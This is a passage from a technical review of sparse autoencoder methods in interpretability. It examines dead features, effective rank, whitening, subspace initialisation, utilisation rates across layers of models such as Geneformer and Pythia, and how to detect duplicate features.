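Within each group, though, effective rank is only loosely related to the share of dead features. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32 one SAE has 45.7% dead features and the other has 0.3%. Layer 23's attention output has a higher effective rank than layer 15's but more dead features at two of the three settings. Raising L0 from 32 to 128 cuts the share of dead features at layer 15's attention output from 80% to 26%, although the effective rank is unchanged.

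### How low rank silences features

An SAE normally starts with its features pointing in random directions. Barez and colleagues list this among the causes of dead features, because some features can start in regions where activations are scarce and gradients are weak. In a TopK SAE, features also have to compete. Simon and colleagues explain the competition through the variance of each feature's pre-activation:

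$$\text{Var}(w_i\cdot x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \lambda_j\,(w_i\cdot e_j)^2$$

Here $e_j$ is the direction of principal component $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the variance along it. If the $\lambda_j$ are similar, features with random directions typically have pre-activations of about the same size. If a few $\lambda_j$ are far larger than the rest, the features aligned with those components have the largest pre-activations on most inputs.

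In the extreme case, suppose that the activations have a mean of zero and vary along only one direction, $e$, so that $x = c\,e$ for some number $c$ that differs between inputs. The pre-activation of feature $i$ is then $c\,(w_i\cdot e)$. The $k$ features with the largest $w_i\cdot e$ are selected whenever $c$ is positive, and the $k$ with the most negative values whenever $c$ is negative. At most $2k$ features fire, however many inputs there are. With $k=64$ and 8,192 features, that is 128, or 1.6% of the dictionary.

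The DNA model Evo1, where mean-centring failed, comes close to this. Four of the 4,096 principal components in the layer that Simon and colleagues tested hold 99% of the variance. Before training, 96% of features were dead. After centring, every feature could rise above zero, but 73% still never reached the top 64, and about 58% remained dead after training.

Simon and colleagues removed the imbalance with PCA whitening, which rescales the activations so that every principal component has the same variance. After whitening, no features were dead at initialisation. They also varied the amount of whitening by replacing each $\lambda_j$ with $\lambda_j^{1-\alpha}$ and raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The share of dead features fell steadily and reached zero at about $\alpha = 0.6$. Because they changed only the spread of the variance, this is good evidence that low rank can cause features to be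 dead at initialisation. Rescaling each coordinate separately, which preserves the correlations between coordinates, reduced the dead share only from 73% to 49%.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, describe how to use whitening for SAEs in general. They subtract the mean $\mu$, decompose the covariance matrix as $EDE^\top$, where $D$ holds the variances $\lambda_j$, and transform each vector:

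$$\tilde{x} = (D+\varepsilon I)^{-1/2}\,E^\top (x-\mu)$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by nearly zero. The SAE encodes $\tilde x$, and a reverse transformation returns its output to the original scale.

On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, whitening raised the accuracy of single-feature classifiers from about 76% to 81%, but lowered explained variance by four percentage points. Some low-variance directions may therefore hold useful information that a rank measurement would discount. Others may be noise, and Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that their SAEs used part of their capacity on it.

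After whitening, a utilisation rate can also be badly misleading in the other direction. In the whitened Evo1 activations, the 4,092 components that originally held 1% of the variance hold 99.9% of it. If an SAE on those activations had no dead features, the layer might seem to use all its dimensions, although it is the most extreme low-rank layer in the study.

### Reviving features at a low-rank site

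If dead features in an attention output reflected a lack of anything to represent, the dead rate should stay high until the activations changed. Wang and colleagues brought it down by changing where the features start. Their method, Active Subspace Initialization, has three steps:

1. Compute the principal components of the centred activations and keep the strongest. Wang and colleagues usually kept 768 of 4,096.
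2. Give every feature a random decoder direction, then project it onto the subspace that those components span.
3. Set each encoder direction equal to the decoder direction.

Training then continues as usual, and features can leave the subspace. Using between 256 and 2,048 components worked well. Starting the features in a random subspace of the same size made the SAEs worse, so the benefit came from choosing directions in which the activations vary.

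The table compares three ways of training an SAE on the attention output of layer 15, with 32,768 features and $k=50$. The figures are averages over three random starts.

| Method | Dead features | Utilisation rate | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 16,144 | 51% | 0.334 |
| TopK with AuxK | 55 | 99.8% | 0.322 |
| TopK with subspace initialisation | 4 | more than 99.9% | 0.317 |

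In a dictionary of a million features, ordinary training left 87% of the features dead, while subspace initialisation combined with SparseAdam left less than 1% dead. The utilisation rate rose from 13% to more than 99%, even though the effective rank of the activations had not changed.

The million-feature result does not isolate the effect of rank. At that size, subspace initialisation without SparseAdam left many features dead, more than AuxK did. AuxK also almost eliminated dead features in the smaller dictionary, although it uses no information about the subspace. Wang and colleagues call low rank "a key cause" of dead features in their conclusion, but elsewhere they write that the causal mechanism is "unresolved" and may involve optimisation or competition between features.

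An offset could also be involved, because their SAEs started with all biases at zero. Projecting the features onto directions of variation removes whatever part of the mean lies outside those directions, so the method might work partly by weakening an offset. Measuring γ at each site would help to separate the two explanations.

The method made little difference when training began with many active features per input and gradually reduced the number, apparently because features drifted out of the subspace during the early phase. On Evo1, Simon and colleagues found that it helped only if they kept one or two components, so that every feature started on the same line or in the same plane.

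The redundancy reading is still plausible, because the revived features may contribute little to the reconstruction. Wang and colleagues concluded this about the features AuxK revives, after finding that SAEs trained with AuxK had the highest reconstruction error for a given number of active features. The table supports their conclusion. Half the dictionary had been dead, yet reviving about 16,000 features with AuxK lowered the error by only 3.4%. Subspace initialisation lowered it by 5.1%. Raising $k$ from 50 to 60 in the ordinary SAE lowered it by 6.8%, even though more than 12,000 features were still dead.

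However, very rare features hardly affect average error, so it is an insensitive test. The results at other layers do not fit the reply well either. Layer 7 has the lowest effective rank of the three attention outputs, so it should have had the least left to represent. Yet AuxK and subspace initialisation reduced error the most there, by 9% and 12% respectively. The SAE with the better reconstruction also had more dead features, 5,308 against 98.

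Wang and colleagues also rated 50 features from an ordinary SAE and 50 from one with subspace initialisation, without knowing which was which. For having a clear pattern, 30 features from the ordinary SAE and 31 from the other received one of the top two scores. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the extra features in use with subspace initialisation were meaningless.

### Why rank does not count features

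Spare dimensions do not imply a small number of features. Recall the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, with five concepts stored in two dimensions. Let $w_1,\dots,w_5$ be unit vectors 72 degrees apart, and suppose that the five concepts vary independently with the same variance $v$. The covariance matrix of the activations is

$$v\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i w_i^\top = \frac{5v}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

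Both dimensions have the same variance, so the effective rank is exactly 2. Two concepts on perpendicular axes would give a covariance matrix of $v$ times the identity, which also has an effective rank of 2. The effective rank therefore doesn't show whether a plane holds two features or five.

Rank does limit something else. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, describe the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

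$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature that is perpendicular to all the others has $C_i = 1$, and one that overlaps with others has a smaller $C_i$. The values of $C_i$ cannot add up to more than the rank of the matrix of feature directions. In the pentagon, each of the five features has two fifths of a dimension, for a total of two. More features can always fit if each one has a smaller share.

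Smaller shares cause a problem when several features are active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. In its example, red, green and blue are stored as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red made of one third red lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. But if each colour can use at most two of the three, every point in the plane represents only one colour.

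The number of dimensions limits how many features can be active at once much more tightly than it limits how many can exist. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a version of this for features that switch on at random and have well-spread directions. With $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, a simple decoder can very probably identify the active ones as long as the expected number of active features is at most of order $d/\log n$. Going from 10,000 features to a million lowers that limit by only a third.

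The attention output of layer 15, for example, has an effective rank of about 2,500, but the SAE with subspace initialisation had 32,764 active features, or about 13 per effective dimension. The million-feature SAE had around 400 per effective dimension. Many of these features may be duplicates or combinations of simpler ones, so the counts don't establish that the attention output is in superposition. But they do show that we can't estimate the rank from the number of active features, or the number of features from the rank. A high rank doesn't imply many features either, because random noise fills every dimension evenly and contains no features.

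Shi and colleagues conclude that the question "How many features does a model have?" needs restating before anyone can answer it, because the number of features a layer can store differs from the number a decoder can read out at once. They found no reports of how many features per dimension can be recovered from a trained network, measured against a stated list of features.

### Which way the inference runs

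Low rank tends to produce dead features, but offsets, sparsity penalties and learning rates produce them too, so their presence does not establish low rank. Simon and colleagues measured one layer of ModernBERT and one of Pythia 70M that had nearly the same effective rank, at 37.6% and 37.5% of their dimensions. In untrained SAEs, 67.5% of features were dead on the ModernBERT layer and 3.6% on the Pythia layer. Centring the activations, which removes the offset, brought both figures to zero, so the difference came from the offsets rather than from rank.

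Predicting dead features from rank is safer, though still uncertain. Simon and colleagues advise whitening when the effective rank, which they calculate from variances, is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. Their table gives the worst layer of each of 19 models, and eight of those layers fall below this threshold. After centring, five of the eight had between 21% and 73% of features dead at initialisation, but the other three had less than 3%. No layer above the threshold had more than 1%.

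There is little reason to infer the rank from an SAE in any case, since measuring it is much cheaper. Simon and colleagues needed only one batch of activations. Even Wang and colleagues' more cautious measurement used 10 million activation vectors, compared with 800 million tokens to train each SAE. A few precautions apply:

- **Use many more vectors than dimensions.** After centring, $N$ vectors have a rank of at most $N-1$, so Sahoo and Junkin would have needed far more than 500 flattened images, or a separate vector for each image patch.
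- **Deal with extreme vectors first.** A few very long ones can make the variation look more concentrated than it is. Wang and colleagues dropped vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, while Simon and colleagues normalised each one.
- **Use the same data as for the utilisation rate**, and state whether the calculation used singular values or variances.
- **Test the discarded directions.** Keep only the strongest components, as Wang and colleagues did, and measure how much of the model's performance survives.

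We can say that a layer's output has dimensions to spare if its effective rank is low and a fraction of its dimensions is enough for nearly full performance. Both are true of Llama's middle attention output. This conclusion applies only to the attention output. The residual stream that receives it has an effective rank of nearly 90% of its dimensions, so other parts of the model use most of the space that attention leaves empty.

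## Comparing utilisation across layers

Utilisation rates can differ greatly between sites in the same layer, as they did between attention outputs and residual streams in Llama Scope, so a comparison across layers should use the same site in each. Comparisons that do this show no consistent trend across models. From the first layers to the last, the rate falls unevenly in one model, rises slightly in another and rises steeply in a third.

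### Three models of cells and proteins

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained an SAE on the residual stream after each layer of Geneformer and scGPT. Both models learn from records of gene activity in single cells and process a cell's genes much as a language model processes words. Geneformer has 18 layers with 1,152 dimensions each, and scGPT has 12 layers with 512. The SAEs used TopK with $k=32$ and had four features per dimension, or 4,608 per layer for Geneformer and 2,048 for scGPT. A feature counted as dead if it fired on none of 100,000 held-out positions, where a position is one gene in one cell.

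Geneformer had no dead features at layer 0. The number rose to 32 at layer 5, dropped to 6 at layer 10, rose to 70 at layer 16 and was 28 in the last layer. In scGPT, the number of dead features fell from 21 at layer 0 to none at layer 4, and no later layer had more than one.

The utilisation rate varied far more across layers in the protein model ESM3 than in Geneformer, where it ranged only from 98.5% to 100%. Simon and colleagues found that over 80% of features were dead in ESM3's early layers and under 20% in its later ones, with the same SAE settings throughout. Utilisation therefore rose from below 20% to above 80%.

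Offsets probably explain most of the variation between ESM3's layers. After centring, no layer had more than 20.8% of features dead at initialisation. The highest figure came from layer 1, whose effective rank is 1.4% of its dimensions, so low rank may explain much of what remained. Kendiukhov subtracted the mean before training, so an offset is unlikely to explain the smaller differences in Geneformer and scGPT.

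Geneformer had more dead features than scGPT, but this does not show that it is more redundant. Kendiukhov trained the SAEs for both models with the same method, using five passes over the data, but the amount of data differed. The Geneformer SAEs were trained on a million positions from a single line of leukaemia cells. The scGPT SAEs were trained on 3.56 million positions from immune, kidney and lung cells, and they had fewer features. The average feature therefore fired about 35,000 times during training in a Geneformer SAE and about 278,000 times in an scGPT SAE. Comparisons between layers of the same model avoid this problem.

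### Annotation and reconstruction in Geneformer

Kendiukhov also measured how well each SAE reconstructed its layer and how many features had a recognisable biological meaning. For each active feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and compared them with five databases of gene functions and interactions. A feature counted as annotated if its genes matched at least one known group more closely than chance would predict. These are the results for seven of the 18 layers:

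| Layer | Dead features | Utilisation rate | Variance explained | Active features annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 83.9% | 58.6% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.5% | 85.3% | 53.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 99.3% | 84.6% | 52.1% |
| 8 | 22 | 99.5% | 80.4% | 45.4% |
| 10 | 6 | 99.9% | 81.0% | 55.8% |
| 16 | 70 | 98.5% | 76.9% | 54.7% |
| 17 | 28 | 99.4% | 76.8% | 47.0% |

Layers 4 and 8 have the same utilisation rate, but they differ by five percentage points in variance explained and by more than eight in annotation rate. Layer 16 has 48 fewer active features than layer 8 but about 400 more annotated ones.

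Layers with more dead features tend to have a smaller share of annotated features, with a rank correlation of about −0.62 across all 18 layers. But the dead features are too few to cause the differences in annotation. If all 70 dead features at layer 16 had been active and annotated, the annotated share there would have risen by less than one percentage point.

The reconstruction figures are evidence against reading the dead features as redundancy. A highly redundant layer should be easy to reconstruct from a few active features, but layer 16, which has the lowest utilisation rate in Geneformer, has the second-worst reconstruction, after layer 17. Variance explained generally falls after layer 4, apart from a small recovery around layers 10 and 11. Since $k$ and the dictionary width are the same for every layer, the later layers seem to be harder to describe with 32 features at a time.

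The rates are also so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish the layers. Almost every feature was used because the dictionary had only four features per dimension. A wider dictionary might show larger differences between layers, or put them in a different order.

### The "mid-layer revival" and the comparison with SVD

Kendiukhov interprets the low number of dead features at layers 9–11 as a "mid-layer revival" of structured representations. The share of annotated features gives this some support, rising from 45.4% at layer 8 to 56.2% at layer 11. Kendiukhov also partly replicated the pattern by training more SAEs on four Geneformer layers, using a mixture of leukaemia and ordinary tissue cells. In these, 40 features at layer 5 had no genes to list, compared with 7 at layer 11. The original SAEs had 32 and 10 dead features at those layers.

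Utilisation adds little to this case. The number of dead features began to fall after layer 5, while annotation kept getting worse until layer 8. The whole drop, from 32 dead features to 6, is about half a percent of the dictionary. With only one SAE per layer, we can't tell how much the count would change with another random seed. Changing the training cells seems to have mattered more than that at the last layer, where the SAE trained on the mixture had only 5 features without genes, compared with 28 dead features in the original.

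Some of the dead features may activate only rarely. A sample of 100,000 positions is equivalent to only about 49 complete cells, and Kendiukhov notes that some features that did not activate in this sample still had gene lists from the full training data.

Kendiukhov's other main claim is that 99.8% of these features are invisible to singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the activations they capture. Kendiukhov takes this as confirmation of "massive superposition". A feature counted as visible if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any of the top 50 SVD axes in its layer. Only 189 of 82,525 features met this threshold.

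Very few features could have passed, because the squared cosines of perpendicular unit vectors with a given axis add up to at most 1. A cosine of 0.7 has a square of 0.49, so at most two perpendicular features can pass for each axis. With 50 axes, at most 100 of a layer's 4,608 features can pass. Kendiukhov found that the features are close to perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.033–0.040, though in an SAE this wide they can't all be exactly perpendicular. We would therefore expect about 98% of them to fail, whatever they represented.

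The top 50 axes also explain only 31–38% of the variance. All 1,152 would explain 100%, so the comparison does not show that the features contain information that a linear method misses. A layer can fail the test without any superposition. Suppose it represents 1,000 concepts in 1,000 perpendicular directions, all with the same variance. The SVD axes are then arbitrary, and almost none of them will line up with a concept.

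Kendiukhov also concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70 to one. This ratio divides the total number of features from 18 layers by the dimensions of only one layer. Including the dimensions of all 18 layers gives a ratio of 3.98, which is the four features per dimension that Kendiukhov chose, multiplied by the average utilisation rate of 99.5%.

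### Active and effective features in Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues profiled Pythia-70M by depth using public SAEs, each with 32,768 features, for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of all six layers. In the MLP output of layer 1, they found 21,000 active and 5,600 effective features, or 64% and 17% of the dictionary. Both counts are far above the layer's 512 dimensions, so neither is evidence that the layer has spare dimensions.

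The effective number rises through the early layers, falls in the middle, rises again and then falls towards the output. MLP outputs have the highest values and attention outputs the lowest. Bereska and colleagues compare the profile with earlier research on intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of coordinates needed to specify a point within the set of activation vectors. That research found a single peak in the early to middle layers, so the second rise in Pythia does not fit that pattern well.

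The shape of this profile is more reliable than the feature counts themselves. Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features for layer 1 in their main text, but a figure caption gives the peak there as 10,000. They repeated the measurement on three random samples of text, but this doesn't test the effect of retraining the SAEs, which might change the profile.

SAEs with an L1 penalty are also harder to compare across layers, because utilisation depends on the penalty coefficient $\lambda$, whose effect varies with the size of the activations. In small networks trained to work out whether groups of bits had an odd or even sum, Bereska and colleagues found that the effective number of features levelled off as the dictionary widened if $\lambda$ was at least 0.1. With $\lambda=0.01$, it kept growing, and with $\lambda=10$, the SAE suppressed its features altogether. Doubling every activation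 vector multiplies the squared error by four but the penalty by only two, so the same $\lambda$ has half as much influence.

This matters because activations tend to grow with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik et al., 2024) confirmed that the average length of residual-stream vectors increases from layer to layer. With a fixed $\lambda$ and no rescaling, the SAEs for later layers would therefore be under less pressure to be sparse. Their utilisation rates could rise even if the layers represented the same number of things.

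The profile can also change when the network itself is trained differently. Bereska and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, to resist images with small, deliberately misleading changes. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced the effective number of features by up to half in the early layers and increased it up to fourfold in the deepest ones. The increase in the deepest layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. A depth profile from one network may therefore not hold for another with the same architecture.

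### Utilisation and model behaviour in Pythia

A research log from February 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, covers 36 TopK SAEs trained on early, middle and late layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Its author replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. If $L$ is the model's normal prediction loss and $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss after the replacement, the score is

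$$2 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}}}{L}$$

A score of 1 means the loss did not change, and 0 means it doubled. The usual measure instead compares the increase in loss with the increase caused by deleting the activations, so these scores are not comparable with those in most other papers.

The log contains both utilisation rates and these scores only for middle layers, in an additional set of 12 SAEs which also covers Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32 features per dimension and was trained on 10 million tokens. The evaluation sample was about 51,000 tokens.

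| Active features per token | Pythia-70M utilisation | Pythia-70M score | Pythia-410M utilisation | Pythia-410M score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.2% | 0.37 | 11.9% | 0.27 |
| 16 | 37.1% | 0.58 | 25.4% | 0.53 |
| 32 | 63.2% | 0.73 | 51.4% | 0.72 |
| 64 | 83.8% | 0.84 | 65.0% | 0.81 |

As $k$ rises within each model, more of the dictionary is used and the model's behaviour is better preserved. Between models, the relationship is much weaker. At $k=32$, the utilisation rates differ by almost 12 percentage points, but the scores for preserved behaviour are practically the same. Part of the gap in utilisation is arithmetic, because the larger model's dictionary is twice as wide at the same $k$.

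Most of the silent features at $k=32$ had not had enough training. The author retrained that SAE for both models on 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and utilisation rose from 61.7% in the main set to 94.7% in the smaller model, and from 50.1% to 94.1% in the larger one. The scores rose to 0.90 in the smaller model and 0.92 in the larger, which had previously scored slightly lower. At $k=8$, training on 50 million tokens raised utilisation in the smaller model from 13.2% to 44.2%.

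A fixed $k$ may not be a fair basis for comparing layers. By the log's estimates, an SAE would need about 62 active features per token to reach a score of 0.90 on the early layer of Pythia-70M, and 117 on the middle layer. For Pythia-410M, the estimates are 107 and 188. At the same $k$, the middle-layer SAE would therefore be a less faithful substitute for its layer than the early-layer SAE. These estimates come from the short training runs, with one SAE per setting, so the exact numbers could change. The late layers are harder to compare because the one from Pythia-70M is the model's last layer and the one from Pythia-410M is not.

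Variance explained would not have revealed the problem. With $k=8$, the SAE for the middle layer of Pythia-410M explained 96.1% of the variance, yet using its reconstructions increased the model's loss by 76.5%. The log traces this to an extremely uneven spread of variance, which it measures with the participation ratio:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

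Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance along principal component $j$. If $n$ components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is $n$. In Pythia-410M, the ratio was 112 at layer 4, 2.0 at layer 5 and 1.2 at layer 12. One direction accounts for nearly all the variance at layer 12, so an SAE can explain most of the variance by reproducing that direction and little else.

### Repetition between layers

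Separate utilisation rates for each layer can't show whether two layers repeat each other. If a layer only passed on its input, its SAE would receive the same activation vectors as the previous layer's SAE and, with the same settings, would have about the same utilisation rate. Both rates might be 95%, although the second layer adds no information. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their own count, which may miss features spread across several layers.

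One way to look for repetition is to match decoder directions between SAEs trained on different layers. Kendiukhov did this for Geneformer, counting two features as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.7. Only 2–3% of features had a match in the next layer. Of the features at layer 0, 114 had a match at layer 1, 67 at layer 4, 10 at layer 8 and none from layer 12 onwards. Of the few features that persisted for four or more layers, only 3.7% had biological annotations, compared with 59.6% of the others. Kendiukhov concludes that each layer rebuilds the biological content.

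However, a low match rate does not rule out repetition between layers. If a layer rotated every activation vector in the same way, it would preserve all the information, but the decoder directions would no longer match. The comparison also lacks a baseline. Even two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starts share only some of their features (54.5% in Peng and colleagues' test). Nobody has published the equivalent figure for Geneformer, so we don't know how far below it the 2–3% match rate is.

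Kendiukhov's second method compares when features fire instead of comparing their directions. It uses pointwise mutual information, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between how often two features fire together and how often they would by chance. For each pair of layers compared (0 and 5, 5 and 11, and 11 and 17), at least 97.4% of the features in the earlier layer had a partner in the later one with a score above 3, meaning that the two fired together more than eight times as often as they would by chance.

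That threshold is low. The average Geneformer feature is active on 0.69% of positions, so a partner of average frequency needs to fire on only 5.6% of the positions where the first feature does. Each feature also had more than 4,500 possible partners, which gave it many chances to meet the threshold. The typical best partner was well above it, firing together with the first feature at about 100 times the chance rate, which suggests that much of the information does carry over in some form. But features that fire together aren't necessarily copies of each other. One of Kendiukhov's examples links a feature for a regulator of cell growth to a later feature for autophagy, a related but distinct process by which cells recycle their own parts.

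In the same analysis of scGPT, 95.7% of the features in layer 4 had a strong partner in layer 0, but only 62.9% of the features in layer 11 had one in layer 8. Utilisation rates don't reflect this difference, since they were 100% in both layers 4 and 11.

A multi-layer SAE avoids having to match separate dictionaries. Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on the residual stream vectors from all layers of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate input, so the same feature can fire at any layer. They did this for several Pythia models, using $k=32$ and 64 features per dimension.

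For each feature $j$ and token $t$, they calculated how the feature's activation was distributed over the layers:

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{z_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} z_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

Here $x_{t,\ell}$ is the token's activation vector at layer $\ell$. The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature fires at only one layer, and 1 if it fires equally strongly at layers 2 and 4.

Lawson and colleagues measured the variance in the layer at which a feature fires, and compared its value for a single token with its value over all the tokens on which the feature fires. If a feature fires only at layer 2 on half of its tokens and only at layer 4 on the other half, the variance is 1 over all its tokens but 0 for each one. The real features behaved rather like this. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance for a feature was 54–88% of the variance for all features together, so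 most features were active at several layers. For a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of the feature's variance over all tokens.

Lawson and colleagues had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and then stay on, which would have been clear evidence of repetition. To their surprise, the results suggest that layers share features but seldom have the same one active for the same token. Yet activation vectors are similar from one layer to the next, and more so in larger models. A feature may fail to persist because its direction drifts between layers, or because other features push it out of the top 32 while the information remains. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift with a tuned lens, a learned transformation that converts each layer's vectors into the form used by the last layer. A feature's activity on a single token then spread over more layers, but the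 overall results were similar.

A shared dictionary also makes it possible to count how often layers reuse features. If $A_\ell$ features are active at layer $\ell$, and $A_{\text{any}}$ are active at one or more layers, the average active feature appears in

$$R = \frac{\sum_\ell A_\ell}{A_{\text{any}}}$$

layers. Six layers with 1,000 active features each give $R=1$ if all 6,000 are different and $R=6$ if every layer uses the same 1,000. Calculated over a whole sample, $R$ measures whether layers share a vocabulary. Calculated for one token at a time and then averaged, it measures whether they carry the same features at the same moment, which is closer to what redundancy means.

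### How to compare layers

None of these studies controls for everything that can make one layer's rate differ from another's. A sound comparison would take the following steps:

1. Record activations at the same site in every layer, using the same inputs. Keep the dictionary width, the number of training tokens and L0 the same. Choose a width at which the rates are not all close to 100%.
2. Centre each layer on its own geometric median. If the SAE has an L1 penalty, also rescale each layer so that its vectors have the same average length, and check that L0 really does match.
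3. Measure γ and the effective rank of each layer, and plot them beside the utilisation rate. If the rate closely follows either one, the geometry of the activations may explain the trend without any change in the number of features.
4. Track the number of dead features during training. The same number of tokens may be enough for one layer and too few for another, so continue until the count has levelled off everywhere.
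5. Train at least three SAEs per layer from different random starts, and compare the difference between layers with the spread within each one.
6. Repeat the comparison at matched reconstruction. Train each layer at several values of L0, find the value at which every layer preserves the model's behaviour equally well, and compare the utilisation rates there.
7. Train a multi-layer SAE if the question is about repetition between layers. If that costs too much, match features between the separate SAEs and report how many match when the same layer is trained twice.

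The number of random starts determines how small a difference the study can detect. If the number of dead features varies between starts with a standard deviation of 10, and each layer has three SAEs, the standard error of the difference between two layers' mean counts is $\sqrt{10^2/3 + 10^2/3} \approx 8.2$. The gap between 6 dead features at Geneformer's layer 10 and 70 at layer 16 would be nearly eight standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The gap between layer 10 and layer 8, which has 22 dead features, would be only about two standard errors.

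Matching reconstruction quality across layers could change the result for Geneformer. At $k=32$, the SAE explains 85.3% of the variance at layer 4 but 76.8% at layer 17. Bringing both to 80% would require a lower $k$ at layer 4 and a higher $k$ at layer 17. Lowering $k$ usually produces more dead features and raising it fewer, so the late layers might end up with the higher utilisation rate. If the order of the layers reverses, the original trend depended on the choice of $k$. If the order stays the same, and the differences are larger than those between random starts, that is good evidence that this kind of SAE finds fewer features in some layers than in others.

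## Checking whether the active features duplicate one another

A dictionary can look fully used because several of its features represent the same thing. This duplication is easiest to see with artificial data, where the researcher knows the true number of features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, generated 50,000 activation vectors from 80 ground-truth features, combining eight at a time. They trained TopK SAEs on these vectors with $k=8$ and 160 features, twice the number used to generate the data.

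To check the result, Song and colleagues paired each ground-truth feature with a different learned one, choosing the pairs with the most similar directions. The average similarity was 0.95 out of 1, so the SAEs had found nearly all the ground-truth features and had 80 learned features left over. In a version with only 40 ground-truth features, they ranked all 160 learned features by similarity to the true ones. Similarity stayed high well past the 40th, so the SAE had learned several good versions of the same feature.

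Song and colleagues do not report how many of the 160 features were active. But with eight active at a time, the average feature fires on 5% of inputs, or about 2,500 of the 50,000 vectors. If the spare features fire as often as the rest, the utilisation rate is 100%, even with a strict frequency cut-off. An SAE that learned each true feature once and never used the other 80 would have a better dictionary but a utilisation rate of 50%.

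SAEs trained from different random starts matched each other less closely (0.77) than they matched the true features. Song and colleagues explain that each run can settle on a different set from among many nearly equivalent features. If every run had learned exactly two copies of each true feature, with unrelated errors, the agreement between runs should have been about $0.95^2$, or 0.90. It was lower, so some true features probably had more copies than others, or some of the spare features were poor matches.

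### Comparing decoder directions

The usual test for duplicates is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions:

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

The sign of the similarity matters when checking for duplicates, because features pointing in opposite directions have a similarity of −1 but do not duplicate each other. Song and colleagues ignored the sign, so they counted a feature pointing the opposite way as a match. Their true features took both negative and positive values, and an SAE with only positive activations would need two opposite features to represent each one.

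Zhang and Wang explain why comparing encoder directions, which determine when features fire, would miss most duplicates. Two features with identical encoders always fire together with the same strength $z$. If their decoder directions are $v_i$ and $v_j$, they add $z v_i + z v_j$ to the reconstruction. A single feature with the decoder direction $v_i + v_j$ would add the same vector with one fewer active feature, so the pressure for sparsity favours merging the two. Merging two features that write the same direction on different inputs would not reduce the number of active features, because only one of them is active at a time. The duplicates that survive training therefore tend to have different encoders. Among the duplicate pairs that Zhang and Wang found in the most active quarter of each dictionary, the average encoder similarity was only 0.43.

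They also checked whether similar decoder directions go with similar meanings. A language model described the features in 95,206 pairs from 136 SAEs, and the researchers compared the descriptions. Features with more similar directions tended to have more similar descriptions, but the rank correlation was only 0.42. Decoder similarity is therefore useful for estimating how common duplicates are, but to judge a particular pair, a researcher should look at the texts that activate it.

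To turn the test into a corrected utilisation rate, we remove the silent features and sort the rest by total activation. We then go down the list, keeping each feature only if its similarity to every feature already kept is below the cut-off. The corrected rate is the number kept divided by $m$. If all 160 features in the artificial example were active and half were close copies, the ordinary rate would be 100% and the corrected rate 50%.

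Joining all linked features into groups and counting the groups instead can give a badly wrong count, because two features in the same group may not be similar. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 45.6 degrees apart, so if A is that close to B, and B is that close to C, A and C may be perpendicular.

### What the cut-off lets through

Zhang and Wang count two features as duplicates if the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors is at least 0.7, and they also tried cut-offs from 0.6 to 0.9. The squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other.

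| Cosine | Angle | Share of squared length in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 53° | 36% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 49% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 64% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% |

If two features count as duplicates at a cosine of 0.7, about half of what one writes, measured by squared length, is still missing from the other. A cosine of 0.7 is nevertheless far above chance in a large layer. In 768 dimensions, random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, and practically none reach 0.7. In eight dimensions, which Song and colleagues used in some of their experiments, about 2% of random pairs reach 0.7.

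The choice of threshold also determines whether compound features count as duplicates. In the SAE that learned "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog" instead of three separate atoms, the two features have a cosine of 0.5 if their parts are perpendicular and equally strong, which is too low to count at a threshold of 0.7. To reach 0.7, the "pet" part must be about 1.5 times as strong as the other part.

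Song and colleagues matched features between two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, while pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore be too low for identifying duplicates. But the upper group extends to 0.9999 and they rated only 20 pairs from each group, so the ratings don't show whether 0.7 or 0.9 is a better cut-off.

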